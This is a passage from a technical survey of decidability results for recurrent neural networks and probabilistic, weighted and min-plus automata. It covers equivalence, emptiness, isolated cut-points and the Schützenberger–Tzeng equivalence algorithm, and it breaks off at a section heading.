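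Yet no single proof system covers every case. Consider any system in which a program can check whether a text is a valid proof, and in which only true equivalences have proofs. If it contained a proof of every true equivalence, the following procedure would decide the problem:

1. Search for a string on which the network and the automaton differ.
2. At the same time, go through all possible texts and check whether any of them is a proof that the two are equivalent.

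One of these searches would always succeed, so together they would decide equivalence. But the equivalence problem is undecidable, so some network is equivalent to the one-state automaton even though the system contains no proof of it.

We can describe such a network for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, assuming they are consistent. Let M go through all proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The network built from M is equivalent to the one-state automaton if and only if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this equivalence. A stronger system may prove it, but that system will leave other equivalences unproved.

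### Does Rice's theorem give a shorter proof?

Before their detailed proof, Marzouk and de la Higuera offer a shorter argument from Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide from a Turing machine's description whether the language it recognises has a given property, if some machines' languages have that property and others' do not. Being the same language as that of a given DFA is such a property. Since RNNs can simulate Turing machines, they argue, no algorithm can decide whether an RNN and a finite automaton are equivalent. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also derives undecidability from the Turing completeness of RNNs, with the halting problem as its main example.

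The argument applies to networks that may keep computing after the last symbol. Any Turing machine can be converted into such a network that accepts the same strings, so an algorithm that decided a property for all these networks would also decide it for all Turing machines.

Rice's theorem can't be applied directly to networks that must answer as soon as the string ends. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that a network is more powerful with an unbounded number of updates than with one update per symbol, the usual practice in deep learning. We can decide whether a network of the weaker kind accepts the string a by running it on a and reading the output. The same question is undecidable for Turing machines, because the machine may never stop. Rice's theorem is therefore false for these networks.

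The language models in the equivalence theorem are of this weaker kind. The detailed proof still applies to them because it spreads the run of M over infinitely many strings and does not require M to halt on any one of them.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability, meaning how easy it is to extract an automaton. But expressive power is only a rough guide to whether equivalence is decidable. Networks that answer immediately cannot recognise every language that a Turing machine can decide, yet their equivalence problem is undecidable. Deterministic pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack, recognise more languages than DFAs, but their equivalence problem is decidable, as Géraud Sénizergues proved in a 1997 paper that Chen and colleagues cite.

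### Is the cut-point language regular?

Marzouk and de la Higuera ended their paper with several open questions, including whether an algorithm can tell if the cut-point language of an RNN language model is regular, at least when the training data came from a regular language.

For these models, the cut-point language is regular for any threshold c above 0. The softmax makes the weight of a string the probability that the model generates exactly that string, so the weights of all finite strings add up to at most 1. At most 1/c strings can therefore have a weight of c or more. If c is 1/10, for example, the cut-point language has at most ten strings, and every finite language is regular.

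Finding those few strings is the hard part. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether an RNN language model gives any string a weight above a given threshold. This also answers another of the open questions. No algorithm can decide whether the cut-point language equals the language of a given DFA, because that DFA may be the one that rejects every string.

An acceptor applies a threshold to one output number and can accept infinitely many strings, so its language may or may not be regular. It is undecidable whether the cut-point language of a reactive PFA is regular, a problem covered in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024). Bollig shows how to turn any reactive PFA into a ReLU network with a threshold that accepts the same non-empty strings. These results imply that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU acceptor is equivalent to some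 DFA.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Marzouk and de la Higuera also asked whether the equivalence problem is undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function like the sigmoid, but its values run from −1 to 1. The question matters in practice because LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used kinds of RNN, use these functions. In his master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), Marzouk restated the theorem for ReLU networks and again left the smooth functions to future research. No answer seems to have appeared since.

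Sigmoid networks can simulate Turing machines, and Kilian and Siegelmann showed that basic questions about whether such networks converge are undecidable even when the network's size is fixed. But their simulation does not keep the halting unit at exactly 0 while M is running. If the unit's value is 0.01, for example, the probability of the next a is slightly above 1/2, so the network differs from the one-state automaton whether or not M ever halts, and the reduction fails. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) simulates Turing machines with a different type of recurrent network and extends the result to sigmoid units only with a small error, which causes the same problem.

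Exact values are unnecessary when the question allows some tolerance. Suppose that for every Turing machine M we can build a sigmoid network with a halting unit that stays at or below 1/4 if M never halts and exceeds 3/4 at some point if it does. We use this unit's value as the score for the end marker in the base-2 softmax, and 0 as the score for a. The probability of stopping then stays below 0.55 if M never halts and rises above 0.62 at some point if it does. Under that assumption, no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether the probability of stopping ever exceeds 0.6.

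Exact equality is harder to analyse, even without a recurrent loop. Bollig considers a logical language for stating properties of feed-forward networks, which process their input in a single pass. The networks can use sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, as well as a logarithmic version of the ReLU. Deciding whether statements in this language can be satisfied is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, the open question of whether an algorithm can decide statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function.

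For a sigmoid network, even agreement on one string can depend on whether an expression with nested exponentials exactly equals a given fraction. Computing more digits will reveal any difference, but cannot confirm that the two are equal.

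## Emptiness: whether a recurrent network accepts any string at all

Emptiness is a special case of equivalence, so wherever emptiness is undecidable, equivalence with DFAs is too. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide emptiness for networks with ReLU hidden units and one sigmoid output unit. This holds whether the network accepts a string when its output is at least 1/2, above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. Bollig excludes the empty string from the language in all three cases.

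The halting neuron gives a quick proof that emptiness is undecidable. A network with this neuron as its output and a threshold of 1/2 accepts one string if the simulated machine halts and none if it runs forever. Bollig's proof needs no Turing machine inside the network. The hidden state is a list of probabilities, as in a PFA, and the networks can be much smaller. The proof first turns any reactive PFA into a network and then shows that emptiness is undecidable for PFAs.

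### From a probabilistic automaton to a network

A PFA has a separate matrix of transition probabilities for each symbol, whereas an RNN has a single matrix W, and the symbol a only adds a vector v_a to the weighted sums. With n states and k symbols, the PFA may have kn² different probabilities, more than an n × n matrix can hold.

Bollig therefore splits each state into k copies, one for each symbol, and lets the automaton enter a copy only when it reads that copy's symbol. The matrices for different symbols then have non-zero entries in different rows, so adding them into one matrix W loses no information. The vector v_a is 0 for the copies for symbol a and −1 for all the others.

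In Bollig's two-state PFA, a leads to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and b swaps them. Splitting gives four hidden units, 1a, 2a, 1b and 2b:

| Unit | Weighted sum | Added on a | Added on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | (1a + 2a + 1b + 2b)/3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2a | 2(1a + 2a + 1b + 2b)/3 | 0 | −1 |
| 1b | 2a + 2b | −1 | 0 |
| 2b | 1a + 1b | −1 | 0 |

The network starts at (1, 0, 0, 0). When it reads a, the weighted sums are (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1). Adding (0, 0, −1, −1) and applying the ReLU gives (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). When it then reads b, the sums are (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the new hidden state is (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Only state 1 accepts, so the output is the sum of 1a and 1b. For ab this is 2/3, the same as in the PFA.

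The −1 always switches off the wrong copies, because their weighted sums are probabilities, which never exceed 1. The output unit subtracts the PFA's threshold from the acceptance probability and applies the sigmoid. The result is at least 1/2 exactly when the probability is at least the threshold, so the sigmoid's irrational values don't matter.

The hidden values stay between 0 and 1, where the ReLU and the saturated linear function agree, so the construction works with either.

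### Post's correspondence problem

Post's correspondence problem gives two words, f₁(x) and f₂(x), for each letter x of an alphabet. The question is whether any non-empty string of letters produces the same result when we replace each letter x by f₁(x) as when we replace it by f₂(x). For example, let

f₁(a) = 1, f₁(b) = 110, f₂(a) = 11, f₂(b) = 10.

The string ab is a solution, because 1 followed by 110 and 11 followed by 10 both give 1110.

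No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary instance of the Post correspondence problem has a solution. The standard proof translates a Turing machine into a list of word pairs. For a sequence of these pairs, joining the first words gives the same string as joining the second words only if that string spells out a complete halting computation. The network's input string therefore contains the Turing machine's computation, and the network only has to check it.

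To compare the two results, Bollig uses a two-state PFA that converts binary strings into probabilities. If p is the probability of being in the accepting state, reading the bit u changes it to (p + u)/2. Starting from 0, the string 1110 takes p through 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and finally 7/16. In binary, 7/16 is 0.0111, and the digits after the point are the input string backwards.

Different strings get different probabilities as long as they begin with 1. Otherwise, 1 and 01 would both get 1/2. Bollig ensures that words begin with 1 by first replacing every 0 with 10 and every 1 with 11.

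One such PFA, A₁, processes all the bits of f₁(x) in a single step when it reads the letter x. Another, A₂, does the same for f₂(x). In the example, their accepting probabilities change as follows:

| Letter | A₁ | A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | p becomes (p + 1)/2 | p becomes (p + 3)/4 |
| b | p becomes (p + 3)/8 | p becomes (p + 1)/4 |

On ab, A₁ goes from 0 to 1/2 to 7/16, and A₂ goes from 0 to 3/4 to 7/16. A combined PFA runs A₁ with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs A₂ and reverses its answer. If A₁ and A₂ accept a string with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combined PFA accepts it with probability

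p = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2.

The acceptance probability is exactly 1/2 if and only if p₁ = p₂, which means the string solves the instance. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a PFA accepts at least one string with probability exactly 1/2.

### From "exactly 1/2" to a threshold

To get from equality to a threshold, Bollig runs two independent copies of the combined PFA and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The probability of this is

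p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

It is never more than 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only if p = 1/2.

| String | f₁ gives | f₂ gives | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 11 | 3/8 | 15/64 |
| b | 110 | 10 | 9/16 | 63/256 |
| ab | 1110 | 1110 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ba | 1101 | 1011 | 7/16 | 63/256 |

With "at least 1/4" as the acceptance rule, the language is non-empty if and only if the instance has a solution.

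The rule "greater than" needs one more step. Rote traces this step to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, who in 1969 gave the first proof that PFA emptiness is undecidable. In the example, p(1 − p) for a string of n letters is always a multiple of 1/(4 · 64ⁿ). The new automaton runs the old one with probability 1/2. With probability 1/8 it enters an extra accepting state, where it stays with probability 1/64 at each letter. Otherwise it rejects.

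The extra state adds 1/(8 · 64ⁿ) to the acceptance probability, which raises it above 1/8 for every solution and for no other string. For b, the total is 63/512 + 1/512 = 1/8, so the automaton still rejects b.

Together with the translation into networks, these reductions prove the emptiness theorem for all three acceptance rules. The difficulty comes from the threshold; it is easy to decide whether two PFAs give every string the same weight.

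### How small the automata can be

Volker Claus proved in 1981 that PFA emptiness is undecidable even for automata with nine states and nine input symbols. Blondel and Canterini, in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension* (2003), proved it for two input symbols and 46 states. Mika Hirvensalo reduced the number of states to 25 in 2007. The smallest cases so far come from Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. Bollig's construction turns each of these automata into a network with one hidden unit per state and symbol.

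| Result | States | Symbols | Part that varies | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blondel and Canterini | 46 | 2 | transition probabilities | 92 |
| Hirvensalo | 25 | 2 | transition probabilities | 50 |
| Rote | 18 | 2 | transition probabilities and start | 36 |
| Rote | 7 | 4 | transition probabilities and start | 28 |
| Rote | 7 | 6 | start only | 42 |
| Rote | 28 | 2 | start only | 56 |

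The results in which only the start varies carry over to networks with fixed weights. There is one network with 42 ReLU units for which no algorithm can decide, for every rational starting vector, whether the network accepts any string. (Rote's abstract gives five symbols for this automaton, but the theorem and its proof use six.)

In Rote's construction, the automaton with seven states and four symbols accepts at most one string. The corresponding 28-unit networks therefore do too, so their languages are regular. Each network is equivalent to some DFA, but no algorithm can find that DFA for every such network.

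Rote's proof encodes the two words of the correspondence problem as decimal fractions v and w, then tests whether −(v − w)² plus a tiny positive term is greater than 0. Tracking this expression as the words grow requires six numbers: 1, v, w, v², w² and vw. A seventh state makes the transition probabilities add up to 1.

Six states are enough to make emptiness undecidable if states can have output values between 0 and 1, instead of only accepting or rejecting. Rote could not reduce this number even with arbitrary rational weights, and suspects that doing so would need a completely different approach. Claus showed that emptiness is decidable for two states.

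All these automata have at least two input symbols. *Decision problems on unary probabilistic and quantum automata* (Hirvensalo and Yakaryılmaz, 2016) shows that, for a single symbol, emptiness is equivalent to the Skolem and positivity problems. Both concern sequences in which each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones. The Skolem problem is to decide whether such a sequence ever reaches 0, and the positivity problem is to decide whether it ever becomes negative. Both had long been open at the time. For RNNs in general, emptiness is undecidable even with one symbol, as the proof with the halting neuron shows.

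### A wide gap does not help

In these proofs, the acceptance probability of a solution exceeds the threshold by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the string's length. Emptiness remains undecidable even if such tiny differences do not count. Condon and Lipton (1989) sketched a proof of this in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, and Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published a more detailed version in a 2003 paper on probabilistic planning.

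Rote's version of the theorem covers PFAs that are promised either to accept some string with probability above 0.99 or to accept every string with probability below 0.01. No algorithm can decide which is the case. The same is true for any narrower pair of margins.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test for zero. Such machines can simulate any Turing machine. The PFA reads a record of a computation, with each counter value in unary. A finite automaton can check everything in this record except whether the counter values change correctly from one step to the next, which requires testing whether two blocks of symbols have the same length.

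Suppose the blocks have lengths i and j. The PFA tosses four coins many times:

- It tosses the red coin 2i times and the orange coin 2j times.
- It tosses the blue and green coins i + j times each.

If red or orange always lands heads and neither blue nor green does, the verdict is "different". In the opposite case, the verdict is "same". Otherwise the test is undecided, which is by far the most likely result.

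If i = j, the PFA tosses all four coins equally often, so both verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, it tosses red 20 times but blue and green 32 times each. Red lands heads every time with probability 2^−20, while the chance that blue or green does is at most 2^−31. The verdict "different" is therefore at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The PFA also counts both lengths modulo 12, which detects every difference that is not a multiple of 12, so the factor of 2,048 holds for every pair of unequal lengths.

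The PFA classifies a whole record as correct if all its length tests give "same", and as incorrect if all give "different". Usually neither happens, so the input has to repeat the record many times. The PFA accepts at the first "correct" verdict and rejects at the tenth "incorrect" one. For a true record of a halting computation, the two verdicts are equally likely, so ten "incorrect" verdicts come before the first "correct" one with probability 1/1,024. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, and the PFA rejects every input with probability at least 0.99.

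For networks, the theorem means that emptiness remains undecidable even with a generous tolerance on the output. But the hidden state still has to be exact. By Rote's estimate, one copy of the record of a ten-step computation yields a verdict of "correct" with probability about 4^−100, and the input needs about 5 · 4^100 copies. A network with 32-bit fixed-point numbers would round such probabilities to 0.

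Condon and Lipton's automata are very large because they must contain the control states of the counter machine. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj showed how to widen the gap of a small automaton. Their construction starts with a PFA that either accepts some string with probability above 1/2 or accepts none. The new automaton reads many strings in a row and runs the old one on each. With probability 0.01, it will accept if the old automaton accepts all the strings. With probability 0.99, it will reject if the old automaton rejects them all. Otherwise, it starts another round.

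If the old automaton accepts no string with probability above 1/2, rejection is at least 99 times as likely as acceptance in every round. If it accepts some string with probability 0.51, then n copies of that string multiply the odds of acceptance by (0.51/0.49)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. Rote calculates that this construction turns d states into 2d + 3, so the six-state case becomes an automaton with 15 states and six symbols, which is enough to make the gap between the two cases arbitrarily wide.

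### Isolated cut-points

The promise in the gap theorem applies to the highest acceptance probability over all strings, not to each string's probability. A PFA that accepts many copies of a record with probability 0.99 may accept somewhat fewer copies with probability 1/2.

A threshold, or cut-point, is isolated if, for some δ > 0, no string has an acceptance probability within δ of it. Michael Rabin proved in 1963 that the cut-point language of a PFA is then regular. Suppose that adding the same continuation to two strings x and y produces one string that is accepted and one that is rejected. The acceptance probabilities of the extended strings differ by at least 2δ, so the probability distributions over states after x and after y must differ by at least 4δ, summed over all states. Only finitely many distributions can be that far apart from each other, so a DFA needs only finitely many states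 to recognize the language.

Bollig's two-state example accepts strings only with probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the cut-point 1/2 is isolated with δ = 1/6. Rabin's argument shows that an equivalent DFA needs at most four states. Two are enough because the letter a always leads to the rejecting state and the letter b swaps the two states. The four-unit network is therefore equivalent to a two-state DFA on all non-empty strings.

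If δ is known, a DFA can be extracted exactly from a PFA. The argument shows that this DFA has at most N states. Two DFAs with at most N states are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to 2N − 2 symbols, so running the PFA on those strings determines the DFA. In the example, N is 4, so strings of up to six symbols are enough.

But no algorithm can check whether a cut-point is isolated. Alberto Bertoni proved this for the cut-point 1/2 in 1975, again with Post's correspondence problem. Rote explains that Bertoni's instances have no solutions, but if a given Turing machine runs forever, the two concatenated strings can agree on longer and longer prefixes, which brings the acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2. If the machine halts, the strings agree only up to a limited length, and 1/2 is isolated. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025) uses a similar theorem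 for the cut-point 0. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm can decide whether a PFA accepts strings with arbitrarily small positive probabilities.

A language can also be regular when the cut-point is not isolated. The PFA that converts binary strings into probabilities produces values arbitrarily close to 1/2, yet with the rule "at least 1/2" it accepts exactly the strings that end in 1.

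Rabin's theorem does not extend to RNNs in general. Let x be 1 for the symbol a and −1 for b, and take two ReLU units that start at 0:

u′ = ReLU(u − v + x) and v′ = ReLU(v − u − x).

The sum u + v is the absolute difference between the numbers of a's and b's. If the network outputs −(u + v) and the threshold is −1/2, it accepts exactly the strings with equally many a's and b's. No finite automaton recognises this language, even though the output is always at least 1/2 away from the threshold. The argument for PFAs fails here because the hidden numbers grow without limit, so infinitely many hidden vectors can be far apart from one another.

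### Intersecting a cut-point language with a DFA

A DFA can describe a set of forbidden strings. Checking a language model against it means deciding whether any forbidden string has a weight of at least c, or equivalently, whether the model's cut-point language and the DFA's language share a string. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this is undecidable for ReLU language models. If the DFA accepts every string, the question becomes whether the cut-point language is empty, which is undecidable by the theorem of Chen and colleagues on string weights.

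Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an RNN language model is consistent, and the network they use also gives a direct proof. The network simulates a Turing machine M and has a one-letter alphabet. Let d be the score for the end marker minus the score for the letter a. The probability of stopping is then 1/(1 + e^−d). While M runs, d equals −2(t + 1) after t letters, so this probability soon becomes very small. If the halting neuron signals at step T, d starts to rise by 1 with each letter and reaches 0 after 3T + 5 letters.

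If M never halts, the empty string has the highest weight, about 0.12, and the model has a probability of about 0.86 of never stopping. If M halts, the string of 3T + 5 letters has a weight above 0.25. With a cut-point of 0.2, the language is therefore empty if and only if M never halts.

The proof depends on models that may never stop. For a model known to be consistent, an algorithm can add up the weights of strings in order of length until the total exceeds 1 − c. No later string can have a weight of c or more, so the algorithm only has to run the DFA on the earlier strings whose weights are at least c.

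## Weighted automata: when equivalence can be checked quickly and when it cannot

Although PFA emptiness is undecidable, a fast algorithm can decide whether two PFAs accept every string with the same probability. It works for all WFAs with rational weights, including negative ones. Kiefer traces the method to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, which contains the idea but no explicit algorithm. Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time version in 1992.

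### The Schützenberger–Tzeng method

The method first combines the two automata into one that computes f₁(w) − f₂(w), the difference between the weights they assign to a string w. If the automata have initial vectors α₁ and α₂ and final vectors η₁ and η₂, the joint automaton has initial vector (α₁, −α₂) and final vector η₁ stacked on η₂. For each symbol, its matrix has the two automata's matrices as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. The zeros keep the two computations separate, and the minus sign subtracts the second weight from the first. The original automata are equivalent if and only if the joint automaton outputs 0 for every string.

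There are infinitely many strings, but the vectors they lead to lie in a space of n = n₁ + n₂ dimensions. The algorithm therefore collects only vectors that point in a new direction:

1. Start a list with the initial vector, which the empty string reaches.
2. Take the next vector from the list and multiply it by the matrix of each symbol.
3. Add a product to the list if it is not a linear combination of the vectors already there.
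4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no more vectors to process.
5. Multiply each vector on the list by the final vector.

If step 5 gives only zeros, the automata are equivalent. Otherwise, they differ on the string that led to a non-zero result.

The algorithm can safely stop at step 4 because matrix multiplication preserves linear combinations. If v₁ and v₂ are on the list and v = 2v₁ − 3v₂, then reading another symbol a gives vM(a) = 2v₁M(a) − 3v₂M(a). When the algorithm stops, v₁M(a) and v₂M(a) are already combinations of vectors on the list, so vM(a) is one too. Longer strings therefore produce only combinations of the listed vectors. If every vector on the list gives 0 when multiplied by the final vector, so does every combination of them.

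For example, we can compare the one-state automaton that gives aⁿ the weight 1/2^(n+1) with a two-state automaton that switches states at every a. Each switch has weight 1/2, and both final weights are 1/2. In the joint automaton, the first two coordinates belong to the two-state automaton. The initial vector is (1, 0, −1), and reading a turns (x, y, z) into (y/2, x/2, z/2).

| String | Vector | New direction? | Difference in weight | Difference if the second final weight is 1/3 |
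|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0, −1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| a | (0, 1/2, −1/2) | yes | 0 | −1/12 |
| aa | (1/4, 0, −1/4) | no, a quarter of the first vector | not needed | not needed |

Two vectors are enough to prove that the original automata agree on all strings. If we change the second final weight to 1/3, the two-state automaton assigns the string *a* the weight 1/6 instead of 1/4, and we detect the difference at the second vector.

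### Length bound and running time

The string for each new vector extends an earlier string on the list by one symbol. A list of d vectors therefore contains no string longer than d − 1, and d is at most n₁ + n₂. This gives Kiefer's bound of n₁ + n₂ − 1 on the length of the shortest distinguishing string. In the example, the bound is 2, but the list has only two vectors, so strings of length at most 1 are enough.

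According to Kiefer, textbooks of the 1970s used the bound in an exponential-time algorithm. For two automata with ten states each and two input symbols, there are 1,048,575 strings of up to 19 symbols to test. The Schützenberger–Tzeng method needs at most 20 vectors and 40 multiplications by a matrix.

For an alphabet of k symbols, Tzeng's algorithm takes on the order of k(n₁ + n₂)⁴ arithmetic operations. Later versions reduce the fourth power to a cube by keeping the list of vectors in echelon form, the staircase pattern that Gaussian elimination produces. Testing a new vector then takes only one round of elimination.

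All this arithmetic has to be exact. Kiefer notes that an orthonormal basis makes the computation more numerically stable. But with rounded numbers, a program cannot always distinguish a very small new direction from a rounding error, so a result of "equivalent" is not a proof.

The same linear algebra finds the smallest WFA equivalent to a given one, also in cubic time. One pass removes directions that no string reaches, and another merges directions that give every continuation the same weight. In the example, both states give every continuation the same weight, so the two-state automaton shrinks to one state. The smallest automata for a function differ only by a change of coordinates.

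### Why the method cannot decide emptiness

The method works because a linear function that is 0 on a basis is 0 on the whole space. A threshold check cannot rely on this, because a linear function can stay below a threshold on every basis vector and exceed it elsewhere. For example, suppose a WFA counts letters, so that its vector after aⁿ is (1, n) and its output is the second coordinate. The list contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose outputs, 0 and 1, are both below 5. But aaaaaa leads to (1, 6), which equals 6 · (1, 1) − 5 · (1, 0), and its output is 6.

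*On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) points out that WFA equivalence is easy to check, even though no algorithm can decide whether one WFA gives every string at least as much weight as another. PFA emptiness is a special case of this undecidable problem, in which one of the automata gives every string the same weight c. Equivalence combines two of these undecidable comparisons, since two WFAs are equivalent if each gives every string at least as much weight as the other does.

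Deciding whether two WFAs agree on every string takes polynomial time, but deciding whether they agree on at least one string is impossible in general. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem in PFAs.

### Faster tests with random numbers

Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues also give a randomised test that works backwards from the joint automaton's final vector. In each of n rounds, it picks a random whole number between 1 and Kn for each symbol, multiplies that symbol's matrix by the number, adds up the resulting matrices, and applies the sum to the current vector. It then multiplies the result by the initial vector.

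After i rounds, this product combines the differences for all strings of length i. The random numbers keep these differences from cancelling. Suppose the automata differ by 1/8 on a and by −1/8 on b. A plain sum would be 0, but the test computes (r_a − r_b)/8, which is 0 only if the random numbers r_a and r_b are equal.

The test never reports a difference between equivalent automata. If the automata differ, the test misses the difference with probability at most 1/K, by a standard theorem about polynomials evaluated at random points. With K = 100, the probability that ten independent runs all miss it is at most 10^−20. Ten runs that find no difference are therefore very strong evidence of equivalence, but not a proof.

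The randomised test takes time proportional to n times the number of non-zero matrix entries. If every state has only a few moves for each symbol, this time grows roughly as n² for a fixed alphabet, compared with n³ for the deterministic method. It was also faster in the group's case studies. A further pass over the stored vectors finds a string on which the automata differ by choosing one symbol at a time so that the result stays non-zero.

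Checking equivalence also takes little memory, at most a power of the logarithm of the input size. *Determinisation and Unambiguisation of Polynomially-Ambiguous Rational Weighted Automata* (2023) uses this to test an exponentially large automaton in polynomial memory. The algorithm computes each weight when it needs it instead of storing the whole automaton.

### Min-plus and max-plus automata

In a min-plus automaton, a run's weight is the sum of the weights of its moves, and a string's value is the smallest weight among its runs. For example, if one state counts the a's in a string and another counts the b's, the value is the smaller of the two counts. Max-plus automata take the largest weight instead.

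Daniel Krob proved in 1994 that equivalence is undecidable for these automata. Simon reported in a 1992 message to an online discussion group, *Are there reductions from Hilbert's 10th problem?*, that nearly everyone in the field had expected the opposite. Krob's reduction starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Daviaud, Guillon and Merlet note that his proof gives the stronger result that no algorithm can decide whether all values of a max-plus automaton are positive.

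Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give a simpler proof in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, using two-counter machines. For each machine, they build a min-plus automaton A, with all weights −1, 0 or 1, that reads a list of the machine's commands. A assigns the list a value of at least 1 if it describes an actual run that halts with both counters at 0, and at most 0 otherwise.

A checks for several kinds of error at once. It takes the minimum over its runs, so one run that finds an error is enough to lower the value. Suppose the machine adds 1 to counter x, but the list then records x as 0. One group of states starts with weight 1 and subtracts 1 whenever x grows. When the list records x as 0, a run can stop and keep its current weight. Here that weight is 1 − 1 = 0, which reveals the error. It would have been 1 if x had really been 0. Another group of states adds 1 whenever x grows,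 and detects where the list wrongly records x as positive.

We can turn this into an equivalence problem by adding one state to A that gives every string the value 0. The new automaton then gives each string the smaller of 0 and A's value. It is equivalent to A if and only if A's value is never 1 or more, which means the machine never halts with both counters at 0. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so none can decide in general whether adding this one state changes A's values.

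The Schützenberger–Tzeng method fails here at its first step because no operation undoes taking a minimum or maximum, so there is no way to build a joint automaton for the difference. The number of states also doesn't limit how long the shortest distinguishing string can be, a problem that *The set of realizations of a max-plus linear sequence is semi-polyhedral* discusses. For example, a two-state max-plus automaton can have one state that gives every string weight 0 and another that starts at −1,000 and adds 1 for each letter. Its value for n letters is max(0, n − 1,000), so it agrees with a one-state automaton of constant value 0 on all strings of up to 1,000 letters and first differs at 1,001. With ordinary weights, two automata with three states in total that are not equivalent must differ on some string of at most 2 letters.

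Some restricted problems are decidable:

- *Deciding Unambiguity and Sequentiality starting from a Finitely Ambiguous Max-Plus Automaton* (2007) notes that equivalence is decidable if there is a fixed limit on the number of accepting runs for each string.
- Almagor and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether all values of a min-plus automaton stay below a threshold, provided that no weight is negative. Even without negative weights, however, it is undecidable whether one automaton's values are always at least as large as another's.
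- *The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)* (2023) covers a coarser comparison, which ignores constant factors.
- *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (2025) shows that an algorithm can decide whether a min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent, a question that Almagor and colleagues had described as open.

### What Griffiths proved

Chen and colleagues write that equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic weighted automata, citing a 1968 theorem by Timothy Griffiths, and give the cubic running time only for deterministic ones. For rational weights, this is a mistake, because the Schützenberger–Tzeng method does not require determinism and also runs in cubic time on nondeterministic automata. Their theorem about RNNs does not depend on the mistaken claim.

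*The unsolvability of the Equivalence Problem for Λ-Free nondeterministic generalized machines* (Griffiths, 1968) considers machines that output strings rather than numbers. Such a machine, now usually called a finite transducer, can choose between several moves for the same symbol, and each move writes a piece of output. "Λ-free" means that this piece is never empty. Two machines are equivalent if, for every input, they can produce the same set of output strings. *On Equivalence and Uniformisation Problems for Finite Transducers* (Filiot, Jecker and colleagues, 2016) cites Griffiths for the result that equivalence of these machines is undecidable.

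The number of runs that produce an output does not matter under this definition. If one machine turns a into b in a single run and another does so in two runs, they are equivalent. If we count runs, they differ, because b has multiplicity 1 in the first machine and 2 in the second.

Tero Harju and Juhani Karhumäki proved in 1991 that equivalence is decidable if the machines must also agree on these multiplicities. Unlike sets of strings, multiplicities can be subtracted, so a version of the linear-algebra argument works. *Revisiting the Equivalence Problem for Finite Multitape Automata* (Worrell, 2013) gives another proof. If two machines with n states in total have different multiplicities, those multiplicities differ for some input and output whose combined length is at most n − 1. Worrell's randomised test takes polynomial time for any fixed number of input and output tapes.

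The contrast remains even if the output alphabet has only one letter. Oscar Ibarra proved in 1978 that ordinary equivalence is still undecidable in this case, and Simon points out that this also follows from Krob's theorem. *Decidability problems for unary output sequential transducers* shows that equivalence with multiplicities is decidable for the same machines.

### Linear second-order networks

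In the RNNs discussed so far, all symbols share one matrix W. A second-order RNN multiplies each entry of the input vector by each entry of the hidden vector. If each symbol is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then each symbol gets its own matrix.

With a linear activation function, which leaves every number unchanged, such a network is a WFA. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2018) proves that linear second-order networks with n hidden units compute exactly the functions of WFAs with n states. The translation copies the initial vector, the matrices and the output weights. Two units are enough for the even-number task. They start at (1, 0), reading a 1 swaps their values, reading a 0 leaves them unchanged, and the first unit is the output.

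If such a network has rational weights, an algorithm can therefore compare it exactly with any WFA, PFA or DFA in polynomial time. An algorithm can also find the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute the same function. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for ReLU language models.

Rabusseau and colleagues show that a linear second-order network's output for any sequence of real vectors is a weighted sum of its outputs for sequences of one-hot vectors, which encode symbols. Two such networks that agree on all strings of symbols therefore agree on all sequences of real vectors.

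An ordinary RNN with linear activation and a linear output can also be written as a weighted finite automaton (WFA). Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to the hidden state lets a single matrix for each symbol compute the update h′ = W h + v_a, so a network with N hidden units becomes a WFA with N + 1 states.

### Where a ReLU breaks the method

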